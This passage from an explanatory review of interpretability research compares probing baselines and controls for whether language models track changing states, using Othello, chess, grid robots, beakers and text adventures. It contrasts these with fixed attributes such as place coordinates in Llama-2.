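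There are three summaries of the moves, none of which simulates a flip. The first contains only the move number and the location of the square. The second adds how far the square is from the latest move, whether one of the last four moves was on the square, and if so, who made it. The third adds whether anyone has played on the square, and if so, which player and how many moves ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever turned over.

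For each summary, the table gives the floor and the share of the headroom above it that each probe recovered. The column headings give each probe's accuracy.

| Richest information in the summary | Floor | Linear, black/white (0.745) | Nonlinear, black/white (0.892) | Linear, mine/theirs (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
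| Who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 (0.81 for mine/theirs) | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The first floor nearly matches a baseline in Nanda and colleagues' study, which always chose the most common colour for each square at each move number and was right 61.8% of the time. Against this floor, even the linear black/white probe seems to have found something. Against the third, it gives

U = (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ −0.28,

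or −0.30 before rounding the floor. Who placed each disc predicts the board better than this probe does, so its score is no evidence that the network has worked out any flips. For the linear mine/theirs probe,

U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93,

or 0.92 before rounding. Since the third summary leaves out only the flips, this headroom consists of their effects, and a weighted sum of the activations recovers nearly all of it.

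Both scores come from the same network, so the negative score means only that black/white coding is the wrong way to read its activations linearly, not that they lack the information.

The 45% for the nonlinear black/white probe is probably low because Garg had about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than the original studies. Garg treats the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time. By the same formula, that works out to about 91% of the headroom, though the comparison is rough because the two samples of positions differ.

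In a separate check, Brodjian and colleagues trained their own networks and fitted mine/theirs probes to a trained network's activations, a random network's activations and the raw list of moves. They scored each probe by the share of errors it removes compared with always guessing each square's most common state.

| Input to the probe | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.577 | 0.583 |
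| Raw moves | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| Trained network | 0.975 | 0.976 |

The random network turns out to be a weak baseline. Its activations contain the moves, but a probe gets much more out of the moves themselves. Measured against the random network, training seems to add 0.40 to the linear score, while against the raw moves it adds only 0.18. (Without flips, the raw moves do about as well as the trained network.)

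The nonlinear column also helps to close the gap in the original argument. The nonlinear probe had 128 hidden units and about 1.2 million training examples, yet it did only slightly better than a linear one on the raw moves. A probe of this size evidently does not learn to replay Othello from a list of moves, so its score of 0.976 on the trained network is hard to attribute to a neatly organized copy of that list. With the raw moves as the baseline, the linear probe achieves (0.975 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 88% of the possible improvement, close to Garg's 92%.

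Garg's method applies equally to probes for fixed attributes, such as a place's coordinates, which can be partly predicted from the spelling of its name.

### Random labels

An older control tests the probe rather than the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how flexible a probe is by training it to predict labels that the network cannot have learned. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

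"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes for parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model. The control task used the same 45 labels as the part-of-speech task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

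The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. However, the large nonlinear probe is almost as accurate on random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the network had sorted words by part of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs during training, did not reliably help.

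Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls but object to this control task because it is quite unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

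This limitation is severe for state variables. The lamp world has only two tokens, so the control task amounts to reporting the latest one. If a network stores the latest token and the lamp's state, each along its own direction, a linear probe would score 100% on both tasks. Its selectivity would then be zero even though the network tracks the lamp. This kind of control task measures how well a probe can look up a label for one token, whereas the problem with an input record is whether the probe can combine many tokens according to the rules of the world.

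### The same commands with different meanings

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for that problem. In their setup, a robot moves around obstacles on an eight-by-eight grid. A program is a list of commands, each of which makes the robot move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker or pick up a marker. The robot's position and direction are state variables.

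Researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 programs. Before each program, the text included five pairs of grids, one from before the program ran and one from after, but never a grid from partway through. Given new pairs of grids, the network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations after each command it generated. They trained probes on these activations to predict the robot's position relative to its starting point, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3 for a nonlinear probe with two.

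The probe could reach these scores even if the activations held only a record of the starting grids and the commands, because the probe itself could learn to run the program. Jin and Rinard call this the "syntactic record" hypothesis. To test it, they changed what the commands mean but kept the same programs and recorded activations. They ran each program under the new meanings to get a new sequence of robot states, then trained a new probe to predict those states from the old activations. If the activations stored only the record, the new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the original ones. If they stored the robot's state under the original meanings, the new probe should do worse, because it would have to convert the original states into the new ones.

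They tried two sets of new meanings. The "flip" version swaps left and right turns. The "adversarial" version changes all five commands:

| Command in the program | Original effect | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | move forward | move forward | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
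| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |

For example, suppose the robot faces north with no obstacles in its way and runs the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original meanings, it ends one square north and one square east of its start, facing east. Under the flip version, it ends one square north and one square west, facing west, the mirror image of the original result. Under the adversarial version, it turns west, moves one square and turns south, so its final state has no simple relation to the original one.

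The probes' scores for the current state fell in every case:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard reject the hypothesis that the activations contain only a record of the input. The order of the scores fits their explanation, since a mirrored state is easier to compute from the original state than an unrelated state is. Scores from earlier in training provide another check, because the network then produced so few different programs that a probe could learn their results. Those scores were equally high under the original and flip meanings, as expected if the probe had learned the results itself.

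The flip version, however, gives cleaner evidence than the adversarial version that the activations hold more than the commands, although its drops are smaller. Under the original meanings, putting down or picking up a marker doesn't change the robot's position or direction, so a probe running the program could ignore those two commands. In the adversarial version, every command turns or moves the robot. This makes the program harder to run even from a perfect record of its commands, which could account for some of the larger drop. The flip version keeps the difficulty about the same, and its drops are 5.9, 2.4 and 1.7 points. These small drops show that a probe with two hidden layers can adapt to new meanings quite well, so its original 82.3 does not measure only what the network computed.

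Some changes of meaning are stronger tests than others. Suppose N now toggles the lamp and T leaves it alone. The new lamp is always in the opposite state to the old one after three tokens, and always in the same state after two. With only three-token histories, a probe for the old lamp can read the new one after a change of sign. A linear probe trained on both lengths would have to combine the old state with whether the length is odd or even, the same obstacle that black/white probes faced with mine/theirs coding. A researcher who tested only three-token histories would therefore see no drop in probe accuracy, even if the network stored only the old lamp's state.

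### Above the floor

A probe that scores above the floor has outperformed one particular summary of the move history. Garg notes that a summary using rules of thumb to approximate flips, such as checking whether the opponent has since played in line with a disc, would score higher than 0.80 and leave less room for a probe to improve on it. A network could in principle store the results of many such rules instead of a board, though the rules would have to be very good to reach 98.6% accuracy.

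*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) avoids labelled probes by comparing the activations of seven language models trained on Othello. But the models all read the same moves, so similar activations could also reflect that shared input.

A high score also does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Nanda and colleagues found signs of a partial mismatch in Othello-GPT. For each position, they compared the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the probe's board, and this became more common towards the end. In those positions, the network cannot have needed a complete and correct board in the form their probe reads. They suggest that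 it may have simpler methods for nearly full boards. Editing the activations is a more direct way to test whether the network uses the information.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of updating, because most of the board stays the same from one move to the next. In random games of standard Othello, a move turns over 2.2 discs on average, according to Brodjian and colleagues, and fills one square, so about 3.2 of the 64 squares change. A black/white readout that was always one move out of date would therefore still be right on 95% of squares, which would close 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.80 and perfect accuracy.

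The linear mine/theirs probe does better than this, with an error rate of 1.4%, or about 0.9 squares per board. But if all those errors fell on squares that had just changed, the probe would miss more than a quarter of the changes. The overall score cannot rule this out because it does not separate changed squares from unchanged ones.

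## Probing studies of properties that stay fixed

An Othello probe that lags one move behind the game loses a little accuracy, but a lag would not reduce the accuracy of a probe for a fixed attribute, such as a city's latitude.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of location and date in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They collected six datasets: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City; historical figures; works of entertainment; and news headlines. They ran each name or headline through the network, usually with no other text, and recorded the residual stream at its last token. They then used linear regression to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or the date when the person died, the work was released or the headline was published.

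R² measures the share of the variation in the target that a probe's predictions explain. On the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, the linear probes reached an R² of 0.91 for world places and 0.36 for New York City. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did slightly better on three of the six datasets and slightly worse on the other three, so a linear probe seems to capture the information that is there.

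Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a linear probe could score well even if the network stored only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could multiply each direction by that country's average latitude and add up the results. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels.

To test this, they trained probes with one country left out. For each target place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was. This share is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for a random one. For the largest model, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network itself represents location. When a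 New York City borough was left out, the share rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance.

They also found single neurons whose activity follows location or date. In the smallest Llama-2, they fixed one "time neuron" at various values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, film or book was written. This changed the decade the model predicted, so the network probably uses some of this information. They do not present the result as evidence of tracking, and they say such representations are not by themselves a dynamic causal world model.

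### What the spelling gives away

Many names contain clues to the target. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg measured how well such clues predict the target, using only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The table compares these scores, which serve as a floor, with those of the published linear probes. Its last column gives the share of the headroom above the floor that the probe on the largest model recovered.

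| Names | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

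Spelling explains a surprising amount, but the probes do much better than the spelling floor on world and US places. In New York City, the smaller model's probe scores below the floor, and the larger model's score lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Because the larger model scored better, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that big enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. Garg points out that a larger model could also be making better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

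The percentages are approximate. Nobody can calculate how well the best possible predictor would locate a place from its name, so Garg sets the ceiling at 1, which can only understate the share recovered. A better spelling-based predictor would raise the floor and lower the share.

### Static word vectors

If a probe beats the spelling floor, the network has added something it learned in training. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asks whether what it learned must be more than a record of which words occur together. Static word embeddings like fastText are such a record, and they give each word one vector regardless of context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of linear probe on these averages, using the same places and historical figures.

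Three common sets of word vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The vectors contain mundane geographical clues. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places are closer to names of American universities such as "purdue". Still, Garg's character counts did at least as well, though with a wider choice of predictors and a slightly different set of names.

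Averaged word vectors don't distinguish between people or places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers only names that have such a vector.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
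| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the article vectors match the language model Pythia on coordinates and nearly match Llama-2 on year of death. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the article vectors, and Llama-2's is less than a third. The article vectors also have an advantage because Barenholtz supplies the right article, whereas a language model has to work out what the name refers to. In addition, they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

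Barenholtz argues that the language models' lead comes mostly from sorting places coarsely, by country. Using the average coordinates of each place's true country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any probe. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2 correlate only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though those from GloVe hardly correlate (0.06 and 0.05).

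Llama-2's activations contain more within-country detail than these correlations suggest. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could linearly predict, a new probe reached within-country correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The ordinary probe probably misses this detail because differences within countries make up so little of the total variation.

When whole continents were left out of the training data, all the probes did worse than guessing the average location of the left-out places. This is a harder test than leaving out one country, because that country's neighbours remain in the training data. The result is evidence against a single global coordinate system that a probe could learn from part of the world and apply to the rest, at least in models of this size.

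### Looking up and keeping track

These studies disagree about the form in which a language model stores geography, but none of them tests whether the model tracks a changing state, because a city's latitude has no update rule. A table with one row per name would achieve a perfect score without ever combining one event with another. The network does some computation to get from the tokens of a name to a location, since averaging Llama-2's own input vectors over those tokens gives an R² of only 0.53 and 0.60, but the result is still a fixed fact about the name.

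Recovering, say, 90% of the headroom therefore means different things in different studies. In Othello, the headroom above a baseline that ignores flips consists of the effects of flips, which the network has to work out from the moves. For world places, the headroom above a spelling baseline consists of facts that the name does not reveal, which the network has to learn in training.

Location becomes a state variable once it belongs to something that moves. Suppose a language model reads this story:

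| Sentence | Last city named | Latitude of that city | Ana's latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is in Paris. | Paris | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| She takes the train to Madrid. | Madrid | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Her brother calls from Oslo. | Oslo | 59.9 | 40.4 |
| She goes back to where she started. | Oslo | 59.9 | 48.9 |

A probe trained on city names would give Ana's location correctly after the first two sentences even if it only read the latest city name. A convincing test of whether it tracks her location needs sentences like the third, which names a city while Ana stays put, and the fourth, in which she moves but no city is named.

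Some studies come close to showing that language models' activations track a changing state. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) asks models where an object ends up in a story, such as a book that someone puts into a basket, which tests their answers rather than their activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probes activations and finds that models gather information about a box's contents only when asked about that box. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, found units in Llama-3.1-8B whose activity correlates with an agent's position in a grid world. But the prompts describe the grid in text, so the units may reflect a position the model reads rather than one it works out from moves.

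The clearest example of a location that changes comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers only on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, but doesn't name the intersections in between. Linear probes identified the current intersection with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the training routes, compared with 0.10 for an untrained network.

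Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the version trained on random routes and found a fixed map as well as a moving position. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from all visits to it and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. The currently active direction represents the taxi's position and changes with every move, while the directions themselves stay the same. A linear regression on these directions predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.53 for an untrained network.

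The evidence that the network uses the position is stronger than the evidence that it uses the coordinates. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the current intersection's direction with that of another intersection one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that leads to the goal from the new intersection, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. They could also read coordinates from the directions, but they did not show that the network uses them.

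### Chess: the board and the players

A chess game also combines a state variable with a fixed attribute, the skill of the players. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read each game one character at a time, in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), and learned to predict the next character. They were given neither the rules nor the board, yet 99.6% and 99.8% of their moves, respectively, were legal.

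The notation "Nf3" gives the knight's new square but not its old one, so one can't tell that g1 is now empty without knowing where the knights stood before. For each of the 64 squares, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose between 13 options: empty, or one of six kinds of piece, each coded as "mine" or "theirs".

The skill probe predicted White's Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's past results. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, a range too narrow for a demanding test. The probe's predictions were off by 150 points on average, but those of a probe on an untrained network were off by only 215. Karvonen therefore trained a second probe to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

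| Network | Board squares | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Probe accuracy for the board peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model and layer 12 in the 16-layer model, while accuracy for skill peaked at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network first computes the board and some possible moves, and that its estimate of skill then affects which move it selects.

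Random networks are a weak baseline, as the Othello results showed, and Karvonen does not include a baseline that uses a simple summary of the moves. The missing baseline matters more for skill than for the board, because strong and weak players may differ in something as simple as their choice of opening, which a probe could detect from a stored list of moves.

Karvonen then edited each property. For the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, without changing the text of the game. If the network uses this representation, its next moves should be legal on a board without the pawn. Karvonen sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions.

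| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to above 90% is limited evidence that the network treats the pawn as gone. Most moves by other pieces are legal on both boards, so a network that merely stopped moving the pawn would also do well. The best evidence is the difference between the two columns. For the edited 16-layer network, at least 92.0 − 85.4 = 6.6% of moves were legal only with the piece removed. One example is moving the queen to c2, which makes sense only if the network treats c2 as empty. However, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

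For skill, Karvonen computed the average activations for 2,000 games by strong players and for 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, with this vector added or subtracted at every character. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rate, counting a draw as half a win.

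| Network and start | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding skill helped little in normal games, but after random moves it raised the 16-layer network's win rate to 2.6 times what it had been. Karvonen's explanation is that the network predicts how the players in a given game would continue, and random moves look like those of bad players. The skill probe's results support this, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random moves as low-skill.

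The same vector worked at all stages of the game, as one would expect for a fixed attribute. A board edit is specific to one piece and square, and it goes out of date as the game moves on. But the skill edit is a less specific test. Strong and weak games differ in many ways, so their average difference may include more than an estimate of skill. A higher win rate is also a much looser prediction than a move to a square that the edit has emptied.

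### A moving readout for a constant target

Karvonen trained the skill probe only on turns 25 to 35, because skill would be hard to judge early in a game. A good estimate of skill has to change as the evidence accumulates, as it did in the example of the unreliable reports of the lamp's colour.

An estimate of a player's skill can also change suddenly. Suppose weak players blunder on 10% of their moves and strong players on 2%, and that the two kinds are equally likely at first. After 20 moves without a blunder, the odds that the player is weak are (0.90/0.98)²⁰ ≈ 0.18 to 1, a probability of 15%. A blunder on the next move multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability to 48%. A readout of this estimate would jump at that move, much as a readout of a captured piece would, although the player's skill has not changed.

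Text unrelated to a fixed property can also change a probe's readout of it. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes for the locations of places became noticeably less accurate when they put ten random tokens before each place's name.

A probe's readout can even reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Google's model Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations to the model and applied the probe at each stage. The probe kept working on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. On questions about the topic of the conversation, it began to score the false answers as more factual than the true ones. In a conversation about the model's consciousness, for example, this happened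 with questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The training data had included prompts in which the model was told to give opposite answers, so the probe was not simply detecting which answer the model had been told to give.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be representing what is true for the role it is playing. In another conversation, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the readout swung back and forth as the speaker changed, although the answer to the question stayed the same. Directions can also differ between layers. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found that when a prompt tells a model to lie, its direction for truth gradually turns away from the honest one in later layers. A researcher who follows a readout through a sequence therefore has to use the same layer throughout.

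## Following a readout through a sequence as the world changes

The time-course test applies one probe at successive positions in a sequence to see whether its output tracks changes in the world. An average score cannot show this. A readout of a state variable should change at a relevant event, stay the same through irrelevant tokens, and return to its earlier value when another event undoes the change.

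### The lamp, switched on and off again

The lamp starts off. The table follows six quantities through the sequence TNNTN.

| Quantity | T | N | N | T | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp on? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Colour | red | red | red | red | red |
| Toggled just now? | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of Ts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Has it ever been on? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
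| Exactly one T so far? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The colour never changes. The event marker returns to "no" at the first N, although the lamp is still on. The tally stays the same through the Ns, but the second T raises it to 2 instead of returning it to 0. The answer to "Has it ever been on?" doesn't return to its earlier value either.

One cycle is also not quite enough, because the answer to "Exactly one T so far?" matches the lamp's state through the whole sequence. Only a third T separates them. A linear probe that reads a stored tally cannot produce this pattern, because each T moves its score in the same direction, but a nonlinear probe can.

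The researcher has to use the same probe and the same layer at every position. If a new probe were trained at each position, each might pick up a different quantity, and the results would not show how one quantity changes over time. A readout that stays flat as the world changes is also hard to interpret, because the network may compute the state only when a prediction depends on it, as language models seem to do in tasks about the contents of boxes.

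### Beakers in BART and T5

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for changing states in BART and T5, language models in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder writes the output. In one dataset, Alchemy, each text declares the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction. They then averaged the encoder's activations over the words that declare a beaker's initial contents, and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict what the beaker holds after the last instruction.

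Unlike in Othello-GPT, each position in this encoder can use information from later text. When a researcher adds an instruction and runs the encoder again, the words about the first beaker get new vectors. The researcher therefore applies the readout to the same place in the text after each run, rather than to successive positions within one run.

The table gives the percentage of beakers whose contents the probe or baseline got exactly right. For models without pretraining, it gives only the best result.

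| Model or baseline | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Pretrained only | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuned only | 62.8 (best) | |
| Random weights | 64.9 (best) | |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Most common final contents | 32.4 | 32.4 |

The "nothing changed" baseline is a natural floor, since it uses only the declared contents. The text determines the final contents, so the ceiling is 100%, and the probe on T5 recovers

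(75.5 − 62.7) / (100 − 62.7) = 34%

of the headroom. Most of what it recovers comes from pretraining on ordinary text, because T5 does nearly as well without fine-tuning.

For BART, Li, Nye and Andreas also separated the beakers that changed from those that did not. The probe was wrong on 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. Its wrong answers were of two kinds: 36.8% gave the beaker's old contents and the rest gave "empty". The old contents are the right answer for an unchanged beaker, so every error of the first kind concerns a changed one. With an overall error rate of 25.0%, and 37.3% of beakers changed, the readout was out of date for

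0.368 × 25.0 / 37.3 ≈ 25%

of changed beakers. It was correct for about 55% and wrongly "empty" for about 20%. The linear readout thus registers many changes but misses a large share of them.

The share of wrong beakers rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that errors accumulate, because more instructions also change more beakers.

Some of the missing information may be present in a nonlinear form. A BART decoder trained to write out the final contents got all seven beakers right in 53.5% of texts, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. On a randomly initialised encoder, it got none right. But a decoder can do a lot of computation itself, so the gap does not measure only what the encoder had computed.

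To check whether the models use this information, the researchers wrote pairs of texts in which the beakers started with the same contents, but the first text described draining one beaker and the second described draining another. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first encoding's vectors for the second beaker with those from the second encoding. If the decoder relies on these vectors, it should now treat both beakers as empty. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. With BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. The replacement vectors could still contain a record of the instruction to drain the beaker rather than the resulting state, since either would make the decoder less likely to generate instructions that use that beaker.

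### Rooms and doors

The second dataset came from TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games in which a player opens doors, picks up keys and moves between rooms. The probe labelled each fact about an object, or a pair of objects, as true, false or unknown. It got all the facts right for 95.2% of objects and pairs with BART and 96.9% with T5. Two baselines scored lower: assuming that nothing had changed gave 74.1%, and choosing the most common final state gave 81.8%.

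These scores are much higher than for the beakers, but the hardest facts were ones that never changed. The error rate was 0.04% for whether something is open, 1.2% for whether one thing is inside another, and 11.8% for which room lies north, south, east or west of which, although the layout of the rooms was the same in every game. The researchers suggest that the text states locations less directly, so the model has to combine distant passages. A fixed attribute can therefore be harder to read out than a state variable, and a high average score in a changing world may have little to do with tracking changes.

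### A flip and its matched control

In Othello-GPT's mine/theirs coding, a disc's label switches with each move unless the move flips the disc. Cao and colleagues therefore treat this switching as a result of the coding rather than a finding about the network.

To isolate the effect of a flip, they compared two legal moves by the same player in each of 1,000 positions. One move flipped exactly one disc, and the other, the control, left that disc alone. To rule out indirect effects, neither the control move nor any disc it flipped could share a row, column or diagonal with that disc. Both moves pass the turn to the same player, so the coding affects them equally.

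A board probe gives each square a score for "mine" and a score for "theirs". The difference between the two scores for the chosen disc was 13.98 units larger after one move than after the other. The scores are logarithmic, so the odds differed by a factor of about a million. The readout therefore responds to whether the disc flipped, not just to the passing of a turn. Many of these games were in the probe's training data, but that cannot easily explain such a large gap between two moves in the same position.

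### The discs flipped on the latest move

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the event marker found by their probe for newly flipped discs. They chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction from the residual stream. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on a board where the disc had not flipped. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, from 1.686 to 0.486. Removing the marker thus removed most of the flip's effect on the predicted moves. However, a disc that has just been flipped is always "theirs", so if the "flipped" and "theirs" directions overlap, the edit may also have weakened the representation of the disc's colour.

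The flipped discs make up most of the difference between one board and the next. A network could in principle compute the current board by starting with the opening board and applying the flips move by move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, but Othello-GPT has only eight. They regard the marker as a hint about how the network computes the board, and leave the rest of the mechanism unexplained.

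### Moves that break the rules

A move's legality depends on the board just before it, but it is a property of the move, not of the board that follows. A readout of legality should therefore behave like an event marker. Cao and colleagues divide illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without outflanking anything, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. Othello-GPT seldom makes any of them. Of 1,000 games it generated by itself, 885 were legal throughout.

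To get enough examples, the researchers took positions from legal games and replaced the move played with an illegal one. A linear probe on the activations at that move separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy (chance is 50%). A second probe, which also had to identify the type of violation, was 78% accurate (chance is 25%). It was weakest on moves to occupied squares, which seems odd because occupancy is the easiest part of the board to work out. This may be because the square is occupied after the move whether or not the move was legal, so the activations have to preserve whether it was occupied before.

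Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activations z moved from one position to the next:

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖.

They compared each step with the usual step at the same point in legal games, and then compared the four steps starting at a given move with the four before it. Illegal moves tended to produce shorter steps. The method rated a randomly chosen illegal move as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. At the best threshold, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones.

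Moves onto occupied squares were harder to detect (60%) than moves onto empty squares that outflank nothing (76%), even though they change the board less. This counts against the explanation that illegal moves produce short steps because they flip nothing and leave the network less to update. The four-step window also makes the results harder to interpret, because the researchers kept the original game's remaining moves after the replaced one, and those moves may not fit the altered board. The method also measures only how much the activations changed, not which variable changed.

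### Counting characters in a line

Ordinary text contains state variables too. In text with a fixed line width, a writer starts a new line when the next word would not fit. To predict the line break, a language model needs the number of characters in the line so far:

c(t) = 0 if token t is a line break, and c(t−1) + length of token t otherwise.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count. One of their examples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped to lines of at most 40 characters. In the table, each word counts as one token, together with the space before it.

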